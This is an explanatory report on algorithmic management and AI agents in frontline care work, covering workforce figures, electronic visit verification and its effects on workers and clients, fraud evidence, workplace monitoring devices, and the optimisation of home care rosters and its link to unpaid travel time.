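# AI Agents as Managers of Frontline Care Workers

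## Care work, algorithmic management and AI agents

Frontline care workers give hands-on care for a living. Some travel between private homes, helping people to wash, dress, eat and take their medicines. Others work as assistants in care homes, or as nurses and nursing assistants on hospital wards. The people they care for may be called residents, patients or service users, depending on the setting. Home care companies mostly say "client", which can cover all of them.

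Managers of frontline care workers decide which worker goes to which client, check that each visit happened, and respond when it did not. Software already does much of this. It logs visits, drafts the weekly plan and turns attendance into scores. In 2026, care companies began to give more of the manager's job to AI agents, programs that can phone a worker, fill a gap in the plan and keep notes on the conversation for next time.

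### The workforce and its managers

The scale of care work is easy to see in England, where the charity Skills for Care counts the workforce every year. Adult social care, meaning help with daily life for adults who need it because of age, illness or disability, had 1.59 million filled posts in 2025/26, according to Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers' Charity Responds to Skills for Care's Latest Workforce Report*. The sector employs more people than the National Health Service, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The King's Fund's *Workforce and carers* counts about 925,000 care workers and support workers in the sector in 2024/25.

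Employers struggle to fill these jobs, though less than they did. Peart (2026), in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*, puts the vacancy rate at 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest since 2015/16. Even so, around 96,000 posts are vacant on any given day, and the rate is about three times that of the wider economy. Annual staff turnover was 23.6%. Staffing problems are worse in home care than in care homes, according to *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* by the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC).

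The care coordinator, the office employee who assigns visits and finds cover for absences, feels all this first. On a typical bad morning, a care worker calls in sick before six, and the coordinator has to reassign that worker's visits before the first client expects breakfast. The coordinator opens the roster, which shows who works when and with which clients, and starts phoning other workers. Choosing whom to call means knowing who lives nearby, who is trained to use a hoist, whom the client will let through the door, and who already did the company a favour last weekend. Some of this information is in the computer, but much of it is in the coordinator's head.

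Field supervisors spend more of their time out of the office. They visit new clients to plan care, accompany new workers, observe visits unannounced, and meet each worker occasionally to discuss how things are going. In England, they work under a registered manager, who is registered with the CQC to run the service and answers to it when things go wrong. The registered manager also handles hiring, complaints, discipline and inspections. In a small company, one person may do all three jobs.

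### Six ways to manage by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or partly, what these managers do: assign, monitor, evaluate, reward and discipline. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, uses a very similar definition that also includes partial automation. So a coordinator who picks the top name from a list ranked by software is taking part in algorithmic management, even though a human made the choice.

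The most widely used framework for algorithmic management comes from *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research from several disciplines. It builds on the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining workers. For each of these, the review identifies two mechanisms that algorithms make possible. Many of its cases come from gig platforms such as Uber and Upwork, and others from warehouses, trucking firms, newsrooms and courts. Few involve paid care, so most of the mechanisms need some adapting to fit it.

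Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending. Restricting means displaying only certain information and allowing only certain actions. Food-delivery couriers chose from the shifts their app displayed without fully understanding what it left out. A home care worker would be in the same position if an app listed three open shifts without revealing that colleagues could see ten. Recommending means steering someone towards the decision that the system's designer prefers. Kellogg and colleagues cite Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. Analysis by its software showed that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as predictive of a need for emergency help as the word "suicide", and the software moved messages containing it up the queue. Volunteers' response time to the texters at highest risk fell from 120 seconds to 39. A more routine example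 in care work is a roster program that suggests a worker for each uncovered visit, which a tired coordinator accepts.

Evaluation works through recording and rating. Recording means collecting detailed data about work, often in real time. In home care, electronic visit verification (EVV) does this by recording where and when a visit starts and ends, usually through a phone app. Rating turns such data, or other people's opinions, into a measure or forecast of performance. Kellogg and colleagues give the example of Care.com, a website where families look for carers. It gave the label "CarePros" to workers who kept a high star rating and answered 75% of messages within 24 hours, and it displayed their profiles more prominently. Care companies that employ their own staff can do something similar with a reliability score, which software computes from attendance and punctuality and which affects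 the shifts a worker gets to see.

Finally, algorithmic management disciplines workers by replacing and rewarding them. A ride-hailing driver whose average rating falls too low can lose their account at once, and plenty of other drivers are ready to take the trips. Employers of care workers cannot normally dismiss people that way, but a worker without guaranteed hours can lose most of their income without being dismissed if the software offers shifts to other people instead. The same software might reward the highest-scoring worker with first pick of the weekend rota, or a compact round with little unpaid travel.

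Employers directed, evaluated and disciplined people long before computers. Kellogg and colleagues think the newer systems differ because they gather far more data, give feedback immediately, let several parties contribute information at once, and are hard to understand. They say the systems are opaque because companies keep their methods secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and even specialists cannot understand some machine-learning systems.

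Their account is critical, and they admit its limits. They say that research on bias lacks comparisons with earlier processes, so nobody can tell when an algorithm treats people worse than the process it replaced. Outcomes also depend on the employer. Three platforms offering similar small online tasks managed their workers quite differently. Competition on Amazon Mechanical Turk kept workers constantly on call, while CloudFactory organised the work more like an assembly line and let workers choose their hours more freely. Care companies can also buy the same software and use it to treat their staff very differently.

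### How common it is

The latest figures cover all sectors together. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick survey, of small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of them already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The figure was 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

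Those last two percentages are shares of the companies that use the tools. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the 36% this way. EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the companies interviewed, which cannot be right, because 47% named customer service and only 42% use the tools at all. So about 15% of the surveyed companies monitor performance this way, and about 13% use the tools for planning and scheduling. The 42% is only a rough guide to how common algorithmic management is, because it includes companies whose only AI is a chatbot for customers.

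In the survey, 90% of companies also said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. Of the companies, 49% do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. These figures offer limited reassurance because the survey's definition includes tools that make a recommendation and leave the last step to a person, and the figures do not show how often that person disagrees.

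In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which Eurofound analysed, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports a separate survey of more than 70,000 EU workers, in which 37% have their hours monitored. This figure is probably higher because even a plain electronic clock-in counts as monitoring of hours.

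How far this applies to care is uncertain. Eurofound found the highest rates among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and lower rates among services and sales workers. The standard classification of occupations puts care assistants and home carers in the services and sales group, along with shop staff, waiters and hairdressers. But a home care worker who logs every visit on a phone may have more in common with a lorry driver than with those workers.

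There is still reason to expect algorithmic management to grow in care. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that public debate focuses too much on how many jobs AI might remove, when the more immediate question for millions of people is what happens to the jobs they keep. Care fits their argument unusually well. Employers with unfilled posts are not looking for fewer care workers, and washing and lifting people is hard to automate, while software can take over office work soonest.

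### From rules to agents

The programs in Kellogg and colleagues' review mostly perform narrow tasks. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, wanted to stop workers and clients from taking their business elsewhere, so its chatbot issued a warning whenever someone typed a word such as "Skype", "phone" or "email". Because such a program matches words, a freelancer who mentions a broken phone would trigger the same warning as one proposing a private deal.

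A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce plausible text, and it can follow instructions, answer questions and hold a conversation. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to operate tools such as a phone line, a messaging account or the roster database. The model receives a goal and a description of the current situation, and produces an instruction for one of the tools. It then receives the result and produces the next instruction, repeating this until the job is done or the agent passes it to a person.

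Suppose a care worker texts the office at 5:50 a.m., "Up all night with my son, can't do the early ones, could still get to Mrs Shah at eleven." Older absence software only lets the worker report being present or absent, and at best takes them off the roster for the day. An agent can work out from the message that the visits at seven, eight and nine need cover and the one at eleven does not. It searches the roster for people who are free nearby and rings one. She agrees, provided somebody else takes her eight o'clock visit. The agent can check whether the swap is possible, propose it to a third worker and update the roster, or it can send the problem to the coordinator.

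No programmer wrote out that sequence in advance, which makes the agent useful but also harder to check. When a company offers shifts by a fixed rule, such as nearest worker first, it can show the rule to anyone who asks. If it uses an agent, it can show a log of the calls and messages, but it is much harder to tell from the log why the model called one worker rather than another. Agents in use often combine both kinds of software, with fixed limits on what the model can do and an ordinary scheduling program for the arithmetic.

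A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so developers add persistent memory, information that an agent stores and reuses in later sessions. After the phone calls above, the agent might save a note that the first worker has a young child and that early starts are risky. Such notes can build up into a worker profile, the stored estimates of one worker's skills, preferences and conduct. They are estimates because a program may have inferred them from very little evidence, such as two bad mornings.

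In that short exchange, the agent also used several of the six mechanisms, though the workers noticed only a text or a phone call. It restricted information, because most of the staff never heard about the extra visits. It also recommended a swap and recorded the replies, and the absence may later lower a reliability score.

### Why care is a hard case

Parcel companies try to save drivers' time. Kellogg and colleagues report a calculation at UPS that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million. The King's Fund notes that pay makes up a large part of home care companies' costs, so they have a similar temptation to save time. But time with a worker is much of what a care client receives. Cutting contact time, the minutes a worker spends with clients rather than on travel, waiting or paperwork, can make a company look efficient while the service gets worse.

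Even contact time is a crude measure. A visit log shows the same entry whether a worker stays ten minutes longer because a client is frightened or because they are finishing a phone call. What clients value often comes from continuity of care, in which the same few workers see the same client over time. A worker who has visited a client for a year might know that he says he has eaten when he has not. A roster can record who visited him and how often, but that knowledge is much harder to record.

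Home care usually takes place in the client's house, with no supervisor present, so the office depends on records and on what the client says. Any device that observes the worker there also observes the client. Kellogg and colleagues describe how employers reuse customer data to assess staff, and a sensor that a family installs to detect falls could also show when the carer arrived. Client ratings may also be unfair. Customers in online labour markets have discriminated in choosing and judging workers, and they are not accountable for their ratings in the way a manager can be. In care, some of the raters will also be confused or in pain.

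Most frontline care workers are women. Men made up a record 22% of England's adult social care workforce in 2024/25, according to THIIS's *New report reveals persistent domestic recruitment and retention challenges*. Pay is low, and the CQC reports that care home workers run twice the usual risk of living in poverty. Many come from abroad. Peart reports that posts held by British nationals fell by 40,000 in the year to 2025/26, while total filled posts rose by 22,000, according to Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade*. If both counts cover the same posts, workers of other nationalities filled about 62,000 more than the year before. The British government has closed the visa route for care workers applying from outside the country.

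This affects contestability, which is how far a worker can learn of a decision, see its basis, dispute it and have it corrected. One part of contestability is human review, in which a person with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it. A right to human review does little for workers who are afraid to use it, and those whose permission to stay in the country depends on their employer have good reason to be afraid. The trade union UNISON has written a Migrant Care Worker Charter for local councils. Senedd Research's *Vacancies and visas* explains that councils that sign it commit to act when care workers face threats over their visas or deportation, and that Cardiff was the first council in Wales to sign.

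## How care workers are monitored

Workers who are afraid to dispute a decision need the record it was based on to be accurate. In home care, that record usually starts with electronic visit verification (EVV), the check-in at each visit. Much of the research on EVV comes from the United States, where federal law pushed every state to adopt it.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress required electronic visit verification (EVV) for personal care services under Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes that the federal and state governments fund together. Over 5 million people get home care through Medicaid, according to *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research group KFF. The amended section of the act, *Electronic Visit Verification System Required for Personal Care Services*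 (2018), lists six items that a state's system must verify: the type of service, the person receiving it, the date, the location, the person providing it, and the start and end times.

A state that does not comply loses part of its federal funding for these services. For personal care, the cut started at 0.25 percentage points and reached 1 point in 2023. Congress also told states to consult care providers so that the system would be "minimally burdensome", and wrote that nobody should read the section as a reason to "impede the manner in which care is delivered".

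The electronic visit verification (EVV) requirement covers visits to people's homes. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, excludes group homes and assisted living with round-the-clock staff. Carers who live with the client are also exempt, as NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance Addresses Significant EVV Questions* explains to state disability officials. States can choose their own technology within limits, and CMS has ruled that an online timesheet alone does not count.

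### From check-in to payment

*Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (HHS OIG, 2026), an audit by the inspector general of the US health department, describes how one state records care workers' visits. A worker who arrives to help a client wash and dress opens an app, logs in, selects the client and the service, and starts the visit. The phone sends its coordinates and the time. She logs out, does her work, then logs in again to end the visit. If she doesn't use the app, she can phone an automated line at the start and end of the visit, and the system identifies the client from the number she is calling from.

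The software compares the coordinates of the worker's phone with the client's address. The care company sees both on a map, with a green tick if they match and a red cross if they do not. Other gaps, such as a missing check-out, raise an alert called an exception, and the visit does not count as verified until someone at the company clears the exception by amending the record and picking a reason from a fixed list. The reasons include forgetting to clock in and selecting the wrong client. A worker who could not check in at all gives the details to the office, where someone types in the whole visit.

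The company bills the state separately. The state's computer checks each claim against verified visits by company, client, type of service and date, and should refuse a claim that has no match. It does not compare the hours, the location or the individual worker, although the law requires the system to record all of them. In one case, check-ins under one worker's name came from a client's house five days in a row, while a different worker signed the timesheets. The company told the auditors that the first worker had car trouble and the second had filled in, which does not explain how the first worker's login was used at the house.

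CMS does not exempt rural areas from electronic visit verification, though a state may run more than one system to allow for weak signals. Workers also commonly call in from the client's landline instead of using GPS, but this can fail too. Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, and all of them reported technical or operational problems. Calls dropped or got a busy signal, and sometimes a worker logged in on time but the system read back a different time. One Ohio worker's government-issued device could take two or three minutes to clock her out, so she had to correct the times on a website afterwards.

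If a visit starts and ends at home, a walk in between need not be recorded, because CMS requires only the locations where the service starts and stops. But in Colorado, if the client asks the worker to meet him in the park, the check-in gets a red cross. The care company can add the park as an alternative location, but the state does not require this because officials believe that the coordinates alone satisfy the law. The auditors disagreed and counted unreviewed crosses as failures.

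Other interviewees faced tighter rules. One worker told Miller and colleagues that the system accepted her check-ins and check-outs only if she stood within 100 feet of an exact point. Case managers usually had to approve outside locations in advance, which could take a long time, and some clients limited their requests for fear of making too many. Several people in Illinois said workers had to sign out before leaving with a client and sign in again on arrival.

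### Correcting the record, and waiting for pay

When the record is wrong, the worker usually has to get it corrected. In Miller and colleagues' interviews, workers hired directly by clients made the corrections themselves, through a system that several interviewees found complicated and slow. Agency workers had to keep asking office staff whether anyone had made the change. Many workers also still had to fill in paper timesheets, and a mismatch between the timesheet and the record could cost them money.

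Interviewees described workers being underpaid and paid late. One client said that if the device mistracked a worker's location, such as by placing her in the house next door, her pay could arrive one to three weeks late. The median wage for this work in Texas was $10.11 an hour in May 2020, so few workers could easily manage the delay. Workers also couldn't check the record themselves, because they had no way of looking up past logins. One worker on a union bargaining committee had heard that the payroll system was too old to show hours worked on the payslip, but she did not believe it.

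Logging in also takes time away from clients. One client estimated that it took workers three to four minutes a shift. For a worker with four clients, that is at least 12 minutes a day. Some clients who needed the toilet as soon as the worker arrived had to wait while she checked in, because a late login would disrupt the rest of the record.

Home support workers in New Zealand have similar complaints, although care companies introduced the apps there. For *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers*, Salter, Vonk and Fromm interviewed 16 workers and ran a focus group with two. One worker had to log in four times for a single client: at home, when she set off, when she arrived and when she finished. Workers could not correct the record themselves, so anyone who forgot to log in had to explain it to the office in their own unpaid time. They also earned little or nothing for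 travel time. GPS data could have confirmed their visits, but the app often failed to locate the client's house, especially in rural areas without mobile coverage.

Several of these workers said companies were pushing to dock their pay if they left a client 15 minutes early. An exact record could help workers as much as employers by showing which visits ran over, but those extra minutes may never be recorded. One worker told Miller and colleagues that she would log out when the system required it and then finish the job she was doing. With a paper timesheet, she and the client could have balanced out the time between themselves.

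These are small interview studies, and their recruitment probably favoured people with grievances. Salter and colleagues found most of their participants, whom they describe as activist-oriented, through a union's Facebook group, and one of the three researchers works for that union. Miller and colleagues recruited through disability networks, unions and home care organisations, among others. Interviews like these can show how EVV goes wrong but not how often. The evidence that people cared about EVV is better. For *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers*, Gallopyn and Iezzoni (2020) interviewed 21 clients and 20 workers about home care in general. They asked no questions about EVV, but 13 of the clients and 10 of the workers commented on it.

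It is less clear whether EVV has driven people out of care work, but clients told Miller and colleagues about workers who had quit because of it. One lived in a shelter for victims of domestic violence and worried that the app collected her location even when she was not using it. Her worry was reasonable, since a Northeastern University study of nine workplace monitoring platforms, not specific to care, found that a third had features that could track a worker's precise location at any time, potentially off the clock. Another worker, who was legally blind and deaf in one ear, could not use EVV effectively and lost her job for failing to report her hours correctly. According to her client, officials never tried to find an alternative.

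None of this shows that EVV has shrunk the workforce, because people leave jobs that pay $10 an hour for many reasons. Illinois introduced EVV in 2014 and Texas in 2015, while most states had until 2021. Comparing turnover in states that adopted EVV early and late would answer the question much better than interviews can.

### Tracking the client too

Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with advocates, activists, and twenty workers and service recipients across the United States. Mateescu found that officials had built electronic visit verification (EVV) on a poor understanding of home care, and that it shifted significant, unacknowledged burdens onto workers and clients. The report's central point is that tracking the worker also indirectly tracks the client's activities and movements. People felt that the system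 treated them as suspects, and this had a chilling effect on the daily lives of disabled and older people.

*Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024), a later article based on interviews with workers and clients, adds that EVV has become a tool for distinguishing more finely between types of paid and unpaid care. This is easiest to see when the worker is a relative, as some Medicaid programmes allow. A daughter who lives nearby and is paid to look after her mother has to record the minute her paid work ends, even if she then stays for supper.

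One client told Gallopyn and Iezzoni that electronic visit verification (EVV) was making disabled people "prisoners in our own homes". Another regularly met a worker in town for 20 minutes to have a leg bag emptied and get something to eat, and could not see how check-ins would work for those meetings. A third asked a worker to stop at the grocery shop on her way over, but the worker refused because she had to clock in at the house first.

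Some apps set a geofence, a virtual boundary around the client's home, and require the worker to be inside it when she clocks in or out. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* cites a 2020 survey in which clients reported leaving home less often because they feared breaking these rules. Letting people register other places in advance solves that problem, but a list of approved places with dates and times reveals a person's social life.

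Electronic visit verification (EVV) creates specific risks for some clients. One woman whom Miller and colleagues interviewed had survived a sexual assault, and her attacker was still stalking her. Before EVV she could give a P.O. box as her address, but the new system required her real one. Others had to share their Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and credit, so that workers could log in. One of them was still in court over a former worker who had stolen her identity. Some systems use voice recognition to confirm that the client is present, which can fail for clients with speech impairments.

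Five of the 13 clients who discussed EVV with Gallopyn and Iezzoni found it helpful in some situations, and three of those five got their care through an agency. The complaints came mainly from people who hired and managed their own workers. That makes sense, because a client who chose the worker and sets the hours may have less use for outside proof that the worker turned up than a client whose agency sends a stranger. Long before the American law, Vuokko (2008), in *Surveillance at workplace and at home*, observed home care workers with their managers and clients as the service adopted mobile technology, and similarly found that people interpreted surveillance differently depending on their position. One client in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study thought that EVV should be a choice, which would suit both groups, but the law leaves little room for that.

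### Whether EVV has reduced fraud

Congress introduced EVV mainly to stop fraud, which was a real problem. *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports that spending on personal care rose from about $10.9 billion in 2012 to $13.3 billion in 2015. Over the same years, indictments of personal care providers and workers rose by 56% and convictions by 33%. Home care is unusually exposed to fraud because the only witness is the client, who may have dementia.

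The Congressional Budget Office projected savings of $290 million over ten years, according to Miller and colleagues. That is an average of $29 million a year, about 0.2% of what Medicaid spent on personal care in 2015.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison for electronic visit verification (EVV) is the number of fraud convictions involving personal care attendants. According to KFF, state fraud units won well over 400 of these a year from 2015 to 2022, which it presents as the period before EVV was fully in place. They made up 43% of the units' fraud convictions. In 2024, the units won 298, or 36%. The number rose to 326 in 2025, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *OIG Releases 2025 Snapshot on Medicaid Fraud Control Unit Performance* (2026). That is about 38% of the 856 fraud convictions in HHS OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report* (2026), if all 326 were for fraud.

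These figures are weak evidence either way. EVV could reduce convictions by deterring fraud or increase them by helping investigators catch it. Convictions also depend on how many cases the fraud units take on, and they can come years after the offence. Most states had to have EVV for personal care by 2021, so the baseline already reflects some use of it.

Recent prosecutions show how easily people get around this monitoring. In August 2026, prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 18 people with billing Medicaid for home care while they were allegedly in prison, on a cruise, at work in a sports stadium or on holiday in Jamaica, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How to get paid for providing home care services in Philadelphia* (2026). David Metcalf, the top federal prosecutor in the city, explained that a worker or client can tap a button or call in. If location services are off, the app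 records no location. If the worker phones in, the system records where the phone is registered, which may be far from the caller.

The Colorado auditors found that many visit records were weak evidence of care. They sampled 160 of 1.3 million claim lines, which are billing entries that can each cover several visits, and found at least one problem with electronic visit verification (EVV) in 91 of them. They estimated that 52% of all the claim lines had such a problem, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 60%. Manual entry was by far the most common problem and affected 62 of the sampled lines. For one client, the company had manually entered all 185 visits in a year. Another claim line covered 29 days of care, but only six of those days had a visit in the system.

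The auditors were checking whether the state had verified visits properly, so the 52% is not a fraud rate. A visit that somebody typed in afterwards may well have happened. The auditors want Colorado to repay $8.0 million because of missing background checks, missing support plans, and claims for too many hours or at too high a rate, not because of the EVV problems. Colorado disputes most of the findings. The sample still shows that EVV was not doing its main job in a large share of cases, because a manual entry is little better than the paper timesheet it replaced.

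CMS's *Ohio Focused Program Integrity Review Final Report* (2026) encourages the state to identify and investigate companies with an unusually high number of visits that were entered manually or adjusted. This is a sensible way to find fraud, but a company may also have many manual entries because its workers cover areas with no phone signal or its clients go out a lot. Unless investigators allow for this, care companies will have a reason to avoid such clients or to press workers not to report errors.

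Billing data may be a better place to look for fraud than electronic visit verification (EVV) records. *Medicare Home Health Fraud* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fraudulent agencies billed about $520 million in 2008, or 3.4% of home health spending by Medicare, the federal scheme for people aged 65 and over. These agencies tended to rely on doctors who referred extremely large numbers of patients, to give unusually uniform care and to serve healthier people. Those patterns can be found in billing data without tracking workers' phones. The finding applies only partly to Medicaid personal care, a different service in which some fraud consists of billing for visits that never happened.

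The HHS inspector general's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024) announced an evaluation of how complete the data are and how states use them. The evaluation may give a better answer, but KFF described it as still under way in February 2026.

### Cameras, microphones and badges

EVV records when a visit starts and ends. Other devices record what happens during the visit, and people usually install them to watch over the client or patient.

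Cameras are the simplest way to monitor care workers. A family that installs one for the client's safety can also see whether the care worker sat down, how she spoke and what she did while the client slept. The family holds the footage, whereas the employer or the state holds the data from electronic visit verification (EVV). The worker may find out about the camera only when a complaint reaches her manager. In a care home, a bedroom camera can film staff washing and changing the resident, and may also film a roommate who never agreed to it. Nobody used to have time to watch hours of footage, but software, including AI agents, can now go through it.

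Audio sensors in a client's home can detect a shout or a thud and alert a relative or a call centre. In care homes, bedroom sensors can let night staff respond to noises instead of opening every door each hour and waking people up. This can help residents sleep better, but it can also create a log of how long a worker took to respond to each alert. If the device stores sound, it also records her conversations with residents, including anything said in confidence. A device that stores only the time and type of noise would raise the alarm just as well, so privacy depends heavily on the settings.

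Hospitals can track nurses and nursing assistants with location badges. Each badge sends a signal to receivers around the building, and software works out which room the wearer is in. A ward can use this to find the nearest nurse, and some badges have a panic button that staff can press if a patient or visitor attacks them. The same data show how long each nurse spent with each patient, how long their breaks were, how often they went to the toilet and how often someone came to see each patient. Badges measure contact time more precisely than visit logs, but neither shows what the worker did during that time.

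Care workers who find jobs through online platforms can be monitored both on the platform and in the home. *Oh, you're watching me* (2025) examines their experiences of this surveillance and places the technology in a longer history, in which society has marginalized domestic workers while their employers could see almost everything they did. On this view, digital technology intensifies an old imbalance that switching off one device would not remove.

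### Safety and proof of work

There are good reasons to monitor care workers, and some monitoring benefits the workers themselves. One client in Ohio told Miller and colleagues that neither workers nor clients minded a clock-in system, because it let workers prove that they were not committing fraud. She objected to GPS, which she thought would drive good people away without curbing fraud. Some interviewees also valued electronic visit verification (EVV) for older people with cognitive impairments, who cannot keep track of whether a worker came on time or at all. A client who depends on someone to get him out of bed can be harmed if nobody notices a missed visit.

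A check-in protects the client only if somebody acts when it does not arrive. One care company told Colorado auditors that it could watch check-ins as they happened and contact workers whose location looked wrong. A company that reviews missing or irregular check-ins only at the end of the month, when it prepares its bills, will learn about a missed visit too late to help the client.

Location tracking could also help keep workers safe. Home care workers go alone into strangers' houses, sometimes at night. If a worker does not check out on time, the office could call her and, if she does not answer, send help to her last known address. Salter and colleagues argue that employers have generally adopted GPS with little thought for privacy and no mechanism to connect it to the safety of workers or clients. A company that says it tracks staff to protect them should be able to name the person who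 responds to a missed check-out late at night.

Users told Miller and colleagues that they wanted a longer grace period for logging in and out, easier corrections, no GPS, and permission for workers to stay logged in when they go out with a client. Removing GPS would make it harder to catch workers who check in from the wrong place, while the other changes would weaken fraud control less. Several interviewees also said that pay problems would be easier to sort out if workers could see their own records. Workers could then use their EVV logs to prove that they did their jobs, which is difficult when only the employer and the state can read them.

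## How software builds rosters and sets staffing levels

A home care roster sets the time of each visit, which determines whether a check-in counts as late. The software that drafts the roster also affects how far a worker travels, how much of her day is paid and how many different workers a client sees in a week. Care homes have no routes to plan, but they have to decide how many people to put on each shift, and some companies use a formula for that.

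### The roster as an optimisation problem

Home care rostering is a version of the vehicle routing problem, in which a company serves scattered customers with a fleet of vehicles at the lowest cost. The model in *Home health care planning with considering flexible starting/ending points and service features* (2022) adds requirements specific to care, such as matching a nurse's skills to the patient's needs and arriving within a set period. Research on scheduling nurses in a rural area appeared in 1974, and detailed models followed in the late 1990s, according to *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing* (2024).

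The program starts with a list of visits, each with an address, a length, required skills and a time window in which it has to take place. It also needs each worker's starting point, qualifications, contracted hours and days off, and the travel time between every pair of addresses.

Some rules are hard constraints, which no roster may break. A worker cannot be in two places at once, and only someone trained to use a hoist can go to a client who needs one. Other considerations go into a cost, a single number that the program tries to make as small as possible. A simple version looks like this:

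cost = travel minutes + a × unfilled visits + b × overtime minutes + c × visits by an unfamiliar worker

The letters a, b and c are weights. If a is 500, the program will add as many as 500 minutes of travel to the roster before it leaves a visit without a worker. If b is 2, it treats a minute of overtime as twice as bad as a minute of travel.

The arithmetic for any one roster is easy, but the number of possible rosters is enormous. Two workers can share ten visits in almost 40 million ways, counting the order in which each does them. Time windows rule out most of these, but a company with hundreds of visits a day still has too many possibilities to check one by one. Many programs therefore build a workable roster and then improve it by swapping visits between workers. The result is usually good but may not be the best possible.

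The program's designer also chooses which concerns become hard constraints, and that choice can matter more than the weights. The model in *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) allows no overtime and no missed time windows, even if every journey and visit takes as long as it plausibly could. Timing is strict because a badly timed dose of diabetes or blood pressure medicine can put someone in hospital. Continuity of care is a hard constraint too, so the same worker must make all of a patient's visits. The agency in the model turns away anyone it cannot schedule this way, including people who would have accepted two workers.

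*Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023), a thesis, presents a model that can skip a patient when a worker is running too late to arrive within the time window. This protects the rest of the round, but in a real company the coordinator has to call the patient and find someone else. The model also plans only one day at a time, so its schedules don't show poor continuity of care, such as a patient seeing five different workers in five days. The thesis recommends longer planning horizons for future work.

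### Choosing the weight on continuity

Suppose a client's regular carer is 25 minutes away this morning, and a worker the client has never met is 10 minutes away. Both are free and qualified. If only travel and familiarity count, each worker's penalty is their travel time in minutes, plus c if they are a stranger to the client.

Sending the regular carer counts as 25 minutes of travel, whatever c is. If c is 10, sending the stranger counts as 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so the software sends the stranger. If c is 20, sending the stranger counts as 30 minutes, so the software sends the regular carer. The choice changes when c passes 15, the difference in minutes between the two journeys, so c is the number of extra minutes of travel the company will accept to send someone the client knows.

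The value of c can't be calculated, so setting it is a management decision, even if the manager keeps the software's default. A good coordinator would use different values for different clients. A client with dementia who panics when a stranger unlocks the door needs a much higher c than one who wants help with the shopping. A program can store a separate c for each client, but somebody has to enter each value and keep it up to date.

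Raising c does not always help, because the program minimises the total for the whole roster. Suppose the regular carer also has a second client five minutes away and cannot reach both in time. If she goes to the first client, 25 minutes away, a stranger travels 10 minutes to the second, and the total is 25 + 10 + c. If she goes to the second client, the stranger travels 10 minutes to the first, and the total is 5 + 10 + c. One client gets a stranger either way, so c makes no difference and the program sends her to the nearer client. The company needs more workers whom both clients know, which requires planning introductions weeks ahead.

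The formula also treats every minute of travel alike, whether or not the company pays for it. If the company pays for travel time, sending the regular carer on the longer journey means paying her for an extra quarter of an hour. If it pays only for time in the client's home, she travels that extra quarter of an hour unpaid.

### Unpaid time between visits

In an invented example, a home care worker in England does eight 30-minute visits, with a 15-minute journey between one visit and the next. Her employer pays £12 an hour for time with clients and nothing for travel, so she earns £48 for four hours of visits. Her seven journeys bring her working time to 5.75 hours, so her real rate is about £8.35 an hour.

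In the year from April 2024, the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over was £11.44 an hour, so the advertised rate of £12 looks lawful, but the pay in this example is not. In Whittlestone v BJP Home Support (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a care worker's travel between visits counts as working time for the minimum wage. The journeys from home to the first visit and back from the last usually do not count. The employer can pay less than £12 an hour for travel time, as long as total pay for the pay period, divided by all the working time in it, reaches the minimum. She should have earned at least £65.78 for the day, which is £17.78 more than she got. To comply while paying only for contact time, the company would need to pay about £16.45 an hour.

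A ruling does not ensure that workers are paid, though. Moore and Hayes (2017), in *Taking worker productivity to a new level?*, studied how two neighbouring councils in south-west England bought home care in 2014 and 2015, after the tribunal's decision. Private companies delivered the care, mostly through workers on zero-hours contracts, under which the employer guarantees no hours. According to Skills for Care, 58% of England's home care workers were on such contracts in 2016. The home care employers' association estimated in 2012 that travel took up 19% of the hours workers made available, and that employers generally did not pay for it.

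Workers told the researchers that they counted the time they spent in uniform as working time. By that measure, only about half of a typical day would be paid. One described committing to a 15-hour day and being paid for between five and eight hours. The paid share is higher in the invented day above, at 70%, partly because that day includes no waiting.

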